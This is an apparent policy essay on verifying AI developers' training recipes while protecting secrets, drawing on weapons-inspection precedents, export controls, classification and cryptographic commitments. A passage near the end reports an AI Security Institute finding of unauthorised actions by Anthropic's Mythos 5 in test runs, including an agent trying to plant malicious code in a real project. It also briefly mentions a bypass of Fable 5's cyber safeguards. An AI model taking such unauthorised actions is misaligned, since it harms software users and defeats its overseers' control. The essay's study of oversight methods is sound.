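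The leak harmed the people who rely on audits, since KPMG could fix the files on the list and leave the others alone. The random sample of 300 rollouts in the earlier example likewise works only if Brackwater cannot predict it. If someone told the company in advance which 300 the inspector would read, it could replace any banned ones and she would find nothing. The regulator can reduce this risk by drawing the sample on the morning of the inspection, so there is no list to steal beforehand.

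The *Blaszczak* decision also means American law may protect Brackwater's secrets better than the regulator's. An inspector who sold the company's environments to a rival could be charged with stealing a trade secret. If she sold the inspection plan to Brackwater, a fraud charge might fail, so a law on recipe inspections should make leaking the plan a separate offence.

### Where an inspector may work next

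US law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. This gives them less reason to go easy on a bank that might hire them. Such a ban would have prevented a move like Sweet's, and his list would have been useless a year later. It would have done less to stop Wada, who leaked while he was still at the regulator and hoping for a job.

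The bank examiners' rule does not stop an examiner from joining the bank's competitors, the move an AI developer worries about most. Reuters reported a proposed ban on working inside two labs at the same time. The ban would prevent an evaluator from carrying secrets between two current assignments, but she could still start at a rival lab the day after the first assignment ended, or take a job with the developer she had just assessed.

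Such a ban would also have to specify whether it applied to individuals or whole organisations. METR has six employees inside Anthropic and an agreement to run two assessments at OpenAI, and CNBC puts its full-time staff at fewer than 50. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could assign different people to each company, but it would have to keep each company's secrets from the staff assigned to the other. If it applied to the whole organisation, METR would have to give up one of the companies, which would have few other assessors to choose from.

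Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the developer she assessed or a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than a developer's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. A one-year cooling-off period would be three times as long as Brackwater's assumed four-month lead.

A year is also a long time for an inspector to stay out of the industry that offers her the most work. Paying a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, for that year would cost $1.8 million at the invented rate of $25,000 per person-month. That is three times the $600,000 estimated earlier for a similar inspection, and almost as much as the $2 million expected loss from a leak. The real cost should be lower, because the inspectors could work for a university, a regulator or another evaluator that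 year.

Many qualified people would probably refuse the work if they were not paid during the ban on job moves. Fewer would refuse if the ban lasted a full year for inspectors who had read the reward functions and less for those who had seen only the stage list.

The cooling-off period should probably be in the law and not only in a contract. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that prevent people from working in their profession.

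### Who pays after a leak

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal inspector who discloses a trade secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year and lose her job. Stealing a trade secret for somebody else's benefit carries up to ten years in prison under a different law, which also applies to private evaluators. That offence requires intent, so it would not cover an inspector who talked carelessly at a conference.

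Brackwater could sue a private inspector for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it would have to prove that she was the source of the leak. A civil court normally requires a probability above 50%. Suppose 100 employees had seen the same files and there was no other evidence. If she was as likely to leak as any one of them, the chance that she was responsible would be 1 in 101. Even if she was ten times as likely, it would be 10 in 110, or about 9%.

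Logs could help prove that the inspector had copied files, but not that she had repeated something from memory. Brackwater would then have to show how much the leak had cost it, which means estimating how soon the rival would have found the same method anyway. The contract could set the compensation in advance, although courts may reject a sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss.

The evaluator might also be unable to pay. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator but less than the $100 million loss in the invented example. Insurance could cover a loss of that size, but with a 2% chance of a leak, the insurer would have to charge more than $2 million to make a profit. Professional liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so they would be more useful against carelessness than theft.

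Fear of being sued can also make an honest evaluator test less or soften her conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This could protect an inspector who published an unwelcome finding through the agreed process, but not one who gave the reward functions to a rival.

If the inspector worked for an international body, Brackwater might not be able to sue her. IAEA inspectors are immune from legal process for their official acts, which stops a government from prosecuting them for findings it dislikes. Selling a trade secret is almost certainly not an official act, but Brackwater might have to persuade a court of that before it would hear the rest of the case.

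The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easier to punish individuals. Staff of its inspectorate sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the director-general can waive their immunity after a serious breach. But the convention exempts the organisation from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. Under similar rules, Brackwater could at best pursue a former inspector, who probably could not pay $100 million.

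## Managed access in weapons inspections

Punishing an inspector after a leak does not make the information secret again, so arms-control treaties also limit what inspectors learn. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, measure and take away. The table shows four ways of checking chemical plants and nuclear warheads.

| Check | What goes in | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden |
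|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a chemical plant | Buildings, equipment and records | The parts that bear on banned weapons | Covered equipment and unrelated papers |
| Test of a chemical sample | A sample from the plant | Whether it contains listed chemicals | Everything else in the sample |
| Information barrier | Radiation from a warhead | A pass or fail light | The measurements |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Two warheads and preset detectors | Whether the counts equal an agreed number | The design of the warheads |

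### Covering equipment at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make either mustard gas or ink. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore visit companies even when nobody suspects a violation. An inspector walking through a plant might learn which catalyst it uses or estimate its output from the size of its tanks. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets through declarations and inspections among the main worries of American companies.

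The Chemical Weapons Convention's most detailed rules on managed access cover challenge inspections, in which one member asks the OPCW to investigate another. No member is known to have requested one. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. The OPCW's instruments can run in a "blinded" mode for this purpose that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals.

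Another option is random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings and the host opens only those. Suppose a site has 40 similar buildings and the inspectors enter eight. If five buildings contain banned work, the inspectors have about a 69% chance of entering at least one of them. If only one does, their chance is 20%.

A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part is not being used for a violation. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* likewise allows members to protect their secrets during all inspections, as long as they still demonstrate compliance.

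The annex also limits how inspectors handle information. They may request only the information they need, and they may not record unrelated facts they come across by chance. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up at that plant.

### Leaks and disputes with industry

The OPCW has carried out thousands of industrial inspections, and there appears to be no public case of a company losing a trade secret through one. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since a company might never notice a leak or might prefer not to publicise it.

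The best-known leak from the OPCW concerned its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, not trade secrets. Internal documents about the investigation became public in 2019, and an OPCW inquiry found in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations.

Outsiders have also tried to break into an inspectorate's networks. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after finding Wi-Fi hacking equipment in their car, which they had parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. An AI inspectorate holding several developers' recipes would be an even more attractive target than Brackwater.

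American companies' worries influenced how the United States joined the convention. The Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. Critics warned that other countries could copy these exceptions and weaken the treaty.

Congress also allowed companies harmed by an OPCW leak to seek damages from the US government, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar rule would give Brackwater a defendant that could pay $100 million.

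### A pass or fail light for warheads

Covering equipment does not work for a nuclear warhead, because the warhead is both the secret and the object to be checked. Existing treaties mostly avoid this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. If a treaty applied to warheads in storage, inspectors would have to tell a real warhead from a fake without learning how to build one.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways to inspect without revealing secrets in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative*, they first looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets. They found none, so they agreed to take sensitive measurements behind an information barrier, a device that processes the data and shows only the result.

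According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*, the test covered three attributes of the plutonium in a sealed container: its presence, its mass and its mix of isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights). The project ended when politics changed in both countries, but scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

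Britain and Norway developed a simpler barrier together from 2007. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes a device that compares measurements with preset criteria and gives a pass or fail. Each country built a prototype from a shared design, with a gamma-ray detector and a green and a red light. They tested the device on radioactive cobalt instead of weapons material. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes a later version that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

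The host needs to know that the barrier does not leak, and the inspector needs to know that the green light is genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston call these tasks certification and authentication in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Doing both is difficult because the host usually keeps the device before the inspection and may not let the inspector examine it after it has measured something classified.

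A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) describes how a host could tamper with measurement electronics at any stage from design to shipping. Some changes are too small for inspectors to detect reliably. One defence is for the inspector to choose one of ten identical circuits for the measurement and take the others apart. If the host had rigged one circuit, there would be a 90% chance that it was among the nine dismantled, though the inspector would still have to recognise the tampering.

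Another weakness of attribute tests is that the host knows exactly what a warhead needs to pass. If the threshold is 2 kilograms of plutonium, the host can remove everything above that from a larger weapon and still pass. Glaser and colleagues therefore prefer to compare each warhead with a template, a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as real.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

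*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a way to compare warheads without ever recording the secret measurements. It adapts the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

Alice has two cups that each contain 30 marbles. She wants to convince Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing that number. She prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each, and Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He would have counted 100 whatever number the cups held, because Alice would have filled the buckets to make up the difference.

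Suppose Alice cheats by putting 30 marbles in one cup and 40 in the other. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 60 so that each cup and its bucket total 100, but there is a 50% chance that Bob swaps the buckets and finds totals of 90 and 110. Over five rounds, the chance of catching her is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%.

In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles:

1. The inspector accepts a reference warhead as real, perhaps because it came from a deployed missile.
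2. Both sides agree on *N*, the number of neutrons each detector should count if nothing is in the beam.
3. The host privately preloads each detector with the number of counts that a real warhead should block at that position.
4. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the item under inspection.
5. The host exposes both objects to equal beams of neutrons, and the detectors add the neutrons that get through to their preloads.
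6. The inspector reads the detectors and accepts the item if every count is close to *N*.

If *N* is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a detector, the host preloads that detector with 700. A genuine item brings the total to 1,000, so the inspector sees the same flat image as with nothing in the beam.

An inspector could still learn the secret from the random variation in the counts. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If every preload were exactly 700, the variance of the total would be 300, and an inspector with enough measurements could work out how many neutrons had come through the warhead. The host therefore draws the preloads from a Poisson distribution too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total has a mean and variance of 1,000 whatever the warhead's design.

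The proposed detectors are tubes of gel with no electronics. A neutron can turn a tiny droplet in the gel into a visible bubble, and bubbles from the preload look the same as new ones. After a successful match, the tubes contain no secret information, so the inspector can examine them for tampering.

According to Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the team first tested the idea by simulating a ball made of layers of tungsten, steel and other materials. They found that the method could detect when tungsten was missing or replaced by lead.

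In 2016 researchers at Princeton reported an experiment with a neutron beam. They used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads and counted neutrons with seven bubble detectors. When the patterns matched, the counts varied only as much as expected. Three of four altered patterns clearly failed. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel cube, was borderline, because a genuine item would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

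Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They pointed out that matching proves only that the objects are alike, so a set of empty containers would pass if the reference were also empty. Someone must authenticate the reference warhead by other means, and inspectors must be sure that nobody swaps it between inspections.

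They also found that mistakes could reveal secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, for example, the inspector would see the entire preload and could work out the image of the warhead. Even small misalignments could leak information over many tests. This risk discourages cheating, since a host that presents a fake may expose its own design, but honest errors can expose it too. Marleau and colleagues suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector could see an abnormal count without knowing where it came from.

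*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes another comparison, which would check both a warhead's shape and its isotopes and scramble the result without electronics or software.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to relevant sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not make it acceptable. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

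The American delegation had two main objections to inspections. It argued that they would do little to catch or deter cheats, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and that they would endanger business secrets and the country's defences against biological attack.

Drug companies had reason to worry about business secrets. A company can spend years developing a strain of microbe, and a thief could grow it from a tiny sample. But the draft protocol had confidentiality rules similar to those for chemical weapons, and the host would have controlled access during routine visits. European governments with large drug industries, such as Britain's and Germany's, also supported the protocol, so business secrets alone seem unlikely to explain its failure.

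Some critics of the American decision put more weight on biodefence. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects that included a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory built from commercial parts. Officials said the work was defensive, but it would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors.

Others point to the Bush administration's general distrust of multilateral treaties. Several other countries also objected, including Iran, which wanted looser controls on exports of biological equipment. The protocol might therefore have failed even with American support.

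Secrecy probably mattered most in combination with the doubts about effectiveness. Stricter inspections would have caught more cheats but exposed more secrets. Managed access could not easily resolve this, because the difference between a defensive and an offensive programme often depends on its owners' intent. Brackwater's rule is easier to inspect in this respect, since it depends on how the company scored its model, not why.

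### What carries over to training records

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that hides something from inspectors must offer other evidence that it is complying. This rule would work well for AI. Brackwater could hide its architecture, but if it refused to show a reward function, it would have to offer equally convincing evidence that the function was lawful.

An inspector could also choose reward functions at random, as weapons inspectors choose buildings. This would work well for finding a widespread violation but poorly for finding a single banned function among thousands. Files are also easier to change or hide than buildings, which stay in place and can be counted by satellite. Brackwater could rewrite a file after the inspector chose it, or leave it off the list, so it would have to commit to both the list and the files' contents before she chose.

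A program could act as an information barrier by reading every reward function and reporting only whether any of them scored an action by its later results. It would have the same weakness as an attribute test for warheads, because Brackwater could write a banned function that avoided whatever the program checked for. Harack argues that inspectors may need to keep their tests secret for this reason. But Brackwater would also want to read the program before giving it access to the files, to make sure it didn't leak information.

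The template method is the hardest to transfer. Warheads of the same type should be nearly identical, but lawful training recipes can differ in almost every detail, and no regulator has an agreed template of a permitted one. If Brackwater's recipe didn't match such a template, the inspector would learn only that the recipe differed from it.

Comparison could still save work on repeat visits. An inspector would first have to read and approve the whole library of reward functions, just as somebody has to authenticate the reference warhead. A later check could then confirm that Brackwater had not changed the library.

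Training records are also weaker evidence than a warhead. Inspectors can test a warhead directly by passing neutrons through it, but a list of training stages only describes a finished run and may have been false from the start.

Another difference is that software is easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a warhead, but they cannot be sure that Brackwater has deleted every copy of a banned environment. A locked cabinet at a chemical plant also protects paper better than digital files, which someone could copy in seconds without removing the originals.

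Easy copying does help with repeated tests, which Marleau and colleagues considered a serious burden for warheads. A neutron measurement can take hours, but a computer can run a random check on a file with very little time or computation. If a cheating party has a 50% chance of passing each independent check, its chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million.

The number of different questions would still need a limit, because even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. The answers to twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million, such as the exact combination of settings in a reward function. The regulator and Brackwater should therefore agree on the questions before the inspector asks them.

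## National-security secrecy as an obstacle to inspection

Under managed access, a company can usually show more if the inspector is not convinced. If a government makes part of the recipe secret, Brackwater cannot show the inspector more of that part, even if it wants to cooperate. The US government could try to impose such secrecy through classification, nuclear law, patent law or export controls, although lawmakers designed none of them for AI training.

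### Which methods the US government can make secret

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the general rules for classified information. An official may classify information only if it is owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as technology related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

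A recipe that Brackwater developed with its own money would generally fail the ownership test. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, so an agency could not easily claim control just because Brackwater had sent it a copy. But the government could classify environments that the company built under a defence contract, because the company produced them for the government.

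An inspection could also create classified information about an unclassified recipe. If the inspector is a federal official, her report is a government document, and her agency might classify her analysis of how training with a reward function enabled the assistant to find software flaws. Brackwater would still be free to publish the function itself.

The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design and the production of weapons-grade material secret from the moment anyone creates it, regardless of who owns it. The act calls this information Restricted Data. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Brackwater's recipe would contain Restricted Data only if it covered nuclear weapons design or the production of weapons-grade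 material, for example through a training environment in which the model adjusts a warhead design.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a law that would let agencies classify AI research done outside government. They conclude that Congress would have to pass such a law, and that courts would probably treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. The government would then have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Brackwater might never challenge such a ban, since it would rather keep its recipe secret.

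The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only those in patent applications. If a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office can order the applicant to keep the invention secret for up to a year at a time. The applicant can seek compensation. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. Brackwater can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, the normal choice for a company that relies on trade secrets.

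### When showing a recipe counts as an export

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology without making it secret from everyone. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). If Brackwater's reward code were controlled, letting a French inspector read it in San Francisco could require the same licence as sending it to France.

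The regulations do not currently single out model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a control on the weights of advanced models, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in a new rule on remote access to chips due to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

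The withdrawal presumably also removes the control entry for weights, and no entry appears to cover ordinary training methods. But weights and unpublished training methods can still fall under the general regulations, and BIS can tell a single company by confidential letter that it now needs a licence.

Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026. It required licences before any foreign national could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's statement in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so Anthropic shut both models off for every customer. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular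 frontier model.

Two weeks later, Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The second letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A similar letter about a training recipe could abruptly stop a foreign inspector's work without the public knowing why.

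Commerce would probably have a stronger legal case with a recipe than it had with Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users who prompt the model never see its weights, architecture or source code, so the company has probably not released the technology. Commerce could reply that users can train a copy on the model's answers, but the regulations don't treat releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

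Access to the weights themselves is probably a release, according to the same essay, and source code is the standard example of one. A foreign inspector could question Brackwater's assistant with little legal risk, but she would learn almost nothing about its training. She would learn far more from the reward functions, but those are source code.

BIS has also expanded the kinds of access it controls. It previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. The November rule requires licences for some of these arrangements, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it that authority. An inspectorate that let foreign staff examine files remotely could not assume that the current interpretation would last.

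The export rules generally don't cover published technology, so the problem arises because Brackwater keeps its recipe secret. If the company posted the whole recipe online, it could usually discuss it with a foreign inspector without a licence.

### What secrecy would do to an inspection

The table shows the usual position for four kinds of material. A new law or an agreement between governments could change it.

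| Status of the material | American inspector without a clearance | Foreign inspector | Public verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | May read it under confidentiality terms | May read it under the same terms | Yes, with redactions |
| Invention under a secrecy order | Needs official permission | Needs official permission | Only if it does not reveal the invention |
| Export-controlled technology | May read it | Needs a licence | Yes, if it leaves out the technology |
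| Classified information or Restricted Data | May not read it | May not read it unless the government agrees to share it | Only after official review |

To read classified files, an inspector needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a specific need to know what the files contain. Clearances normally go only to citizens and can take months. These requirements would exclude many members of an already small profession, and the government that classified a training recipe would also decide who could inspect it.

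A foreign regulator's demand could conflict directly with export law. Suppose the European Commission demanded Brackwater's reward functions while a Commerce letter forbade the company to send them without a licence. Refusing the Commission could cost up to €30 million in the earlier example, but a wilful export violation can carry up to 20 years in prison, so Brackwater's executives would probably accept the fine.

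Treaty inspectors would need an exception to the export rules, which already have one for certain items sent to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspections. The Commerce Department could write another for an AI inspectorate, but a licence exception would not give inspectors access to classified files. For those, both governments would need a special agreement or a method that hides the secret from the inspector, as information barriers do for warheads.

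Government contracts would create the largest gap in Brackwater's inspection. Suppose 200 of its 4,000 environments come from classified defence work, and 100 of those use banned agentic rewards. An inspector who sampled 300 environments from the whole library would have a better than 99.9% chance of drawing at least one of the banned ones, but she would have no chance if she could sample only the unclassified environments. She could then honestly report only that she had found no violation in the 95% of the library open to her.

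Brackwater could keep the defence model separate and sell only a commercial version. But if it fine-tuned the commercial model on the defence model's solutions to long repair tasks, the origin of those examples might be classified, which would prevent the inspector from tracing them.

The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law. This would help only if somebody with access could recognise the violation and report it. A law could require Brackwater to declare how many environments and how much computing time are classified, and have an inspector with security clearance check the classified portion. The inspector's agency could agree beforehand that the finding, "complied" or "did not comply", would be unclassified.

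### Secrecy in the government's own tests

The American government already keeps many details of its own AI testing secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine certain models before release.

The order also classified the process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would get access to models up to 30 days before release, and that only participating companies would see the finished framework. The framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. A recipe inspectorate would need rules on the same subjects but cannot learn from this framework.

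The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight by Congress or the public, which companies may release products. A White House spokesperson replied that not everything unclassified would be broadcast to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

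The government's first release, in September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

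According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an index of the withheld records lists the seven-page framework and a seven-page draft executive order. The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government claimed the national-security exemption, along with other exemptions, for the framework and the emails. As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on these claims.

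The government can classify the framework more easily than a private recipe because the government wrote the framework. The emails are a closer parallel to Brackwater's case, because the government is claiming national-security protection for documents that it says draw on confidential customer lists companies had submitted. An inspector's report on Brackwater would also combine commercial secrets with national-security protection.

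Officials can also stop publication without classifying anything. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, used to publish its assessments. In June, administration officials told it to stop while they carried out the new order, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit, since renamed, was still not publishing research in November. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

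### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

The framework's secrecy also leaves foreign governments unsure what they may test. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with those governments.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, sometimes during development. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays the report but includes no explanation from Anthropic. The British government said only that the two continued to work together closely.

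American secrecy does not seem to be to blame. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction that followed a US government review.

Those tests suggest another possible explanation. The institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Neither explanation is established, so the case is not evidence that secrecy law kept the institute out, but it does show that an evaluator who depends on a company's consent can lose access to the next model.

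### Should governments classify training methods?

The main argument for classification is that it could deny a powerful method to rival states. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to nuclear fuel and better algorithms to nuclear science. They cite the Second World War, when physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. Publication might have corrected the faulty measurements that led German scientists to reject graphite and turn to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

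Distillation and the quick reproduction of R1's central effect suggest that a training method may be harder to protect than that measurement. If rivals would catch up in four months anyway, classifying the method could protect the lead for at most four months, unless classification also slowed them down. But the executive order's default is ten years when an official cannot set an earlier date, so restrictions on inspectors could last 30 times as long as the lead.

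Stricter secrecy might slow rivals somewhat, because it would stop companies from publishing papers and make it riskier for staff to take knowledge to a competitor. It would also slow research at home. If the government had classified the transformer, for example, other American companies could not have built on it so quickly. This objection matters less to people who want AI development to slow down, including some supporters of rules like Brackwater's.

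The loss of outside checks should worry them more. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". If officials misread Brackwater's reward code and wrongly cleared the company, no independent researcher could correct them. Officials might also be reluctant to find a violation in a model their own defence department was using.

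The case for secrecy is much stronger for the content of particular environments, such as copies of classified defence software, than for general training methods. An agency could classify that content without classifying whether each reward depends on one output or a series of actions. A foreign inspector could then receive the facts relevant to Brackwater's rule without learning what the model was trained on, although she would still need a way to verify them.

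## Committing to a recipe and opening only parts of it

If Brackwater shows an inspector a few facts from its recipe, it must also convince her that they come from the original records. If the company registered a commitment to those records before training, she could detect any later edit. A Merkle tree, which commits to many items at once, lets the company show one part of the recipe while keeping the rest hidden.

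### From a hash to a salted hash

Most commitments use a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

Suppose Brackwater's stage list has one entry for each of the four permitted kinds of training, ending with RL on single-answer problems. The company hashes the list and registers the resulting hash with the regulator before training. An inspector who later receives the list hashes it herself and compares the two hashes.

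*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names two properties that a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that nobody can later open it to different contents, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents before it is opened. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only contents that are hard to guess.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is easy to guess. If Brackwater hashed that number alone, a rival with a laptop could hash a thousand plausible values and check for a match in well under a second.

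Brackwater can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to the field before hashing it:

*c* = H(*salt*, *field*)

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a 32-byte salt for each item. The rival would then have to try its thousand learning rates with each of 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, which no computer could do. Brackwater opens the field by giving the inspector both the learning rate and the salt.

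Every field needs its own salt. If all the fields shared one, the first opening would reveal it, and the inspector could work out the other settings by trial and error.

### Opening a single stage

With one hash for the whole list, Brackwater has to show all of it or none of it. A Merkle tree removes that restriction:

1. Brackwater salts and hashes each stage separately, which gives the codes *c₁*, *c₂*, *c₃* and *c₄*.
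2. It hashes the codes in pairs, so that *a* = H(*c₁*, *c₂*) and *b* = H(*c₃*, *c₄*).
3. It hashes the two results together and registers only the final code, the root *R* = H(*a*, *b*).

To open stage 4, Brackwater gives the inspector the stage's description and salt, along with *c₃* and *a*. She computes *c₄* from the description and salt, then *b* from *c₃* and *c₄*, and finally *R* from *a* and *b*. If her result matches the registered root, stage 4 has not changed since training began. She learns nothing about the other three stages, because their salts are still secret.

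Opening one item out of *n* takes about log₂ *n* extra codes, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains. For a log with 10,000 entries, that is 14 codes, or 448 bytes. Merkle commitments are also well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites the existing standard for them in Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites.

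### How many records to open

The stage list records only what Brackwater planned, so the inspector needs records from the run to check what the company did. Suppose the company logs its RL in 10,000 units, each containing a batch of rollouts from one environment and the reward function that scored them.

Brackwater cannot commit to the rollouts before training, because the model produces them during training. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data in advance, but concedes that it is unclear how to extend this to RL. Brackwater could instead commit to the environments and reward functions at the start, and to each batch of rollouts as it finishes.

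The company would then have to seal the whole log before anyone chose a sample. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses this order when a customer outsources fine-tuning. The provider salts and hashes a record of every training step, links each record to the previous one and seals them all under a Merkle root.

If a fraction *f* of the units breaks the rule, a unit opened at random is lawful with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* independent picks are all lawful is (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of catching at least one banned unit is

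*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If a banned agentic stage makes up 2% of the log, or 200 units, and the inspector opens 150 at random, *P* is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The formula allows for picking the same unit twice. If she never repeats a pick, *P* rises from 95.2% to 95.3%.

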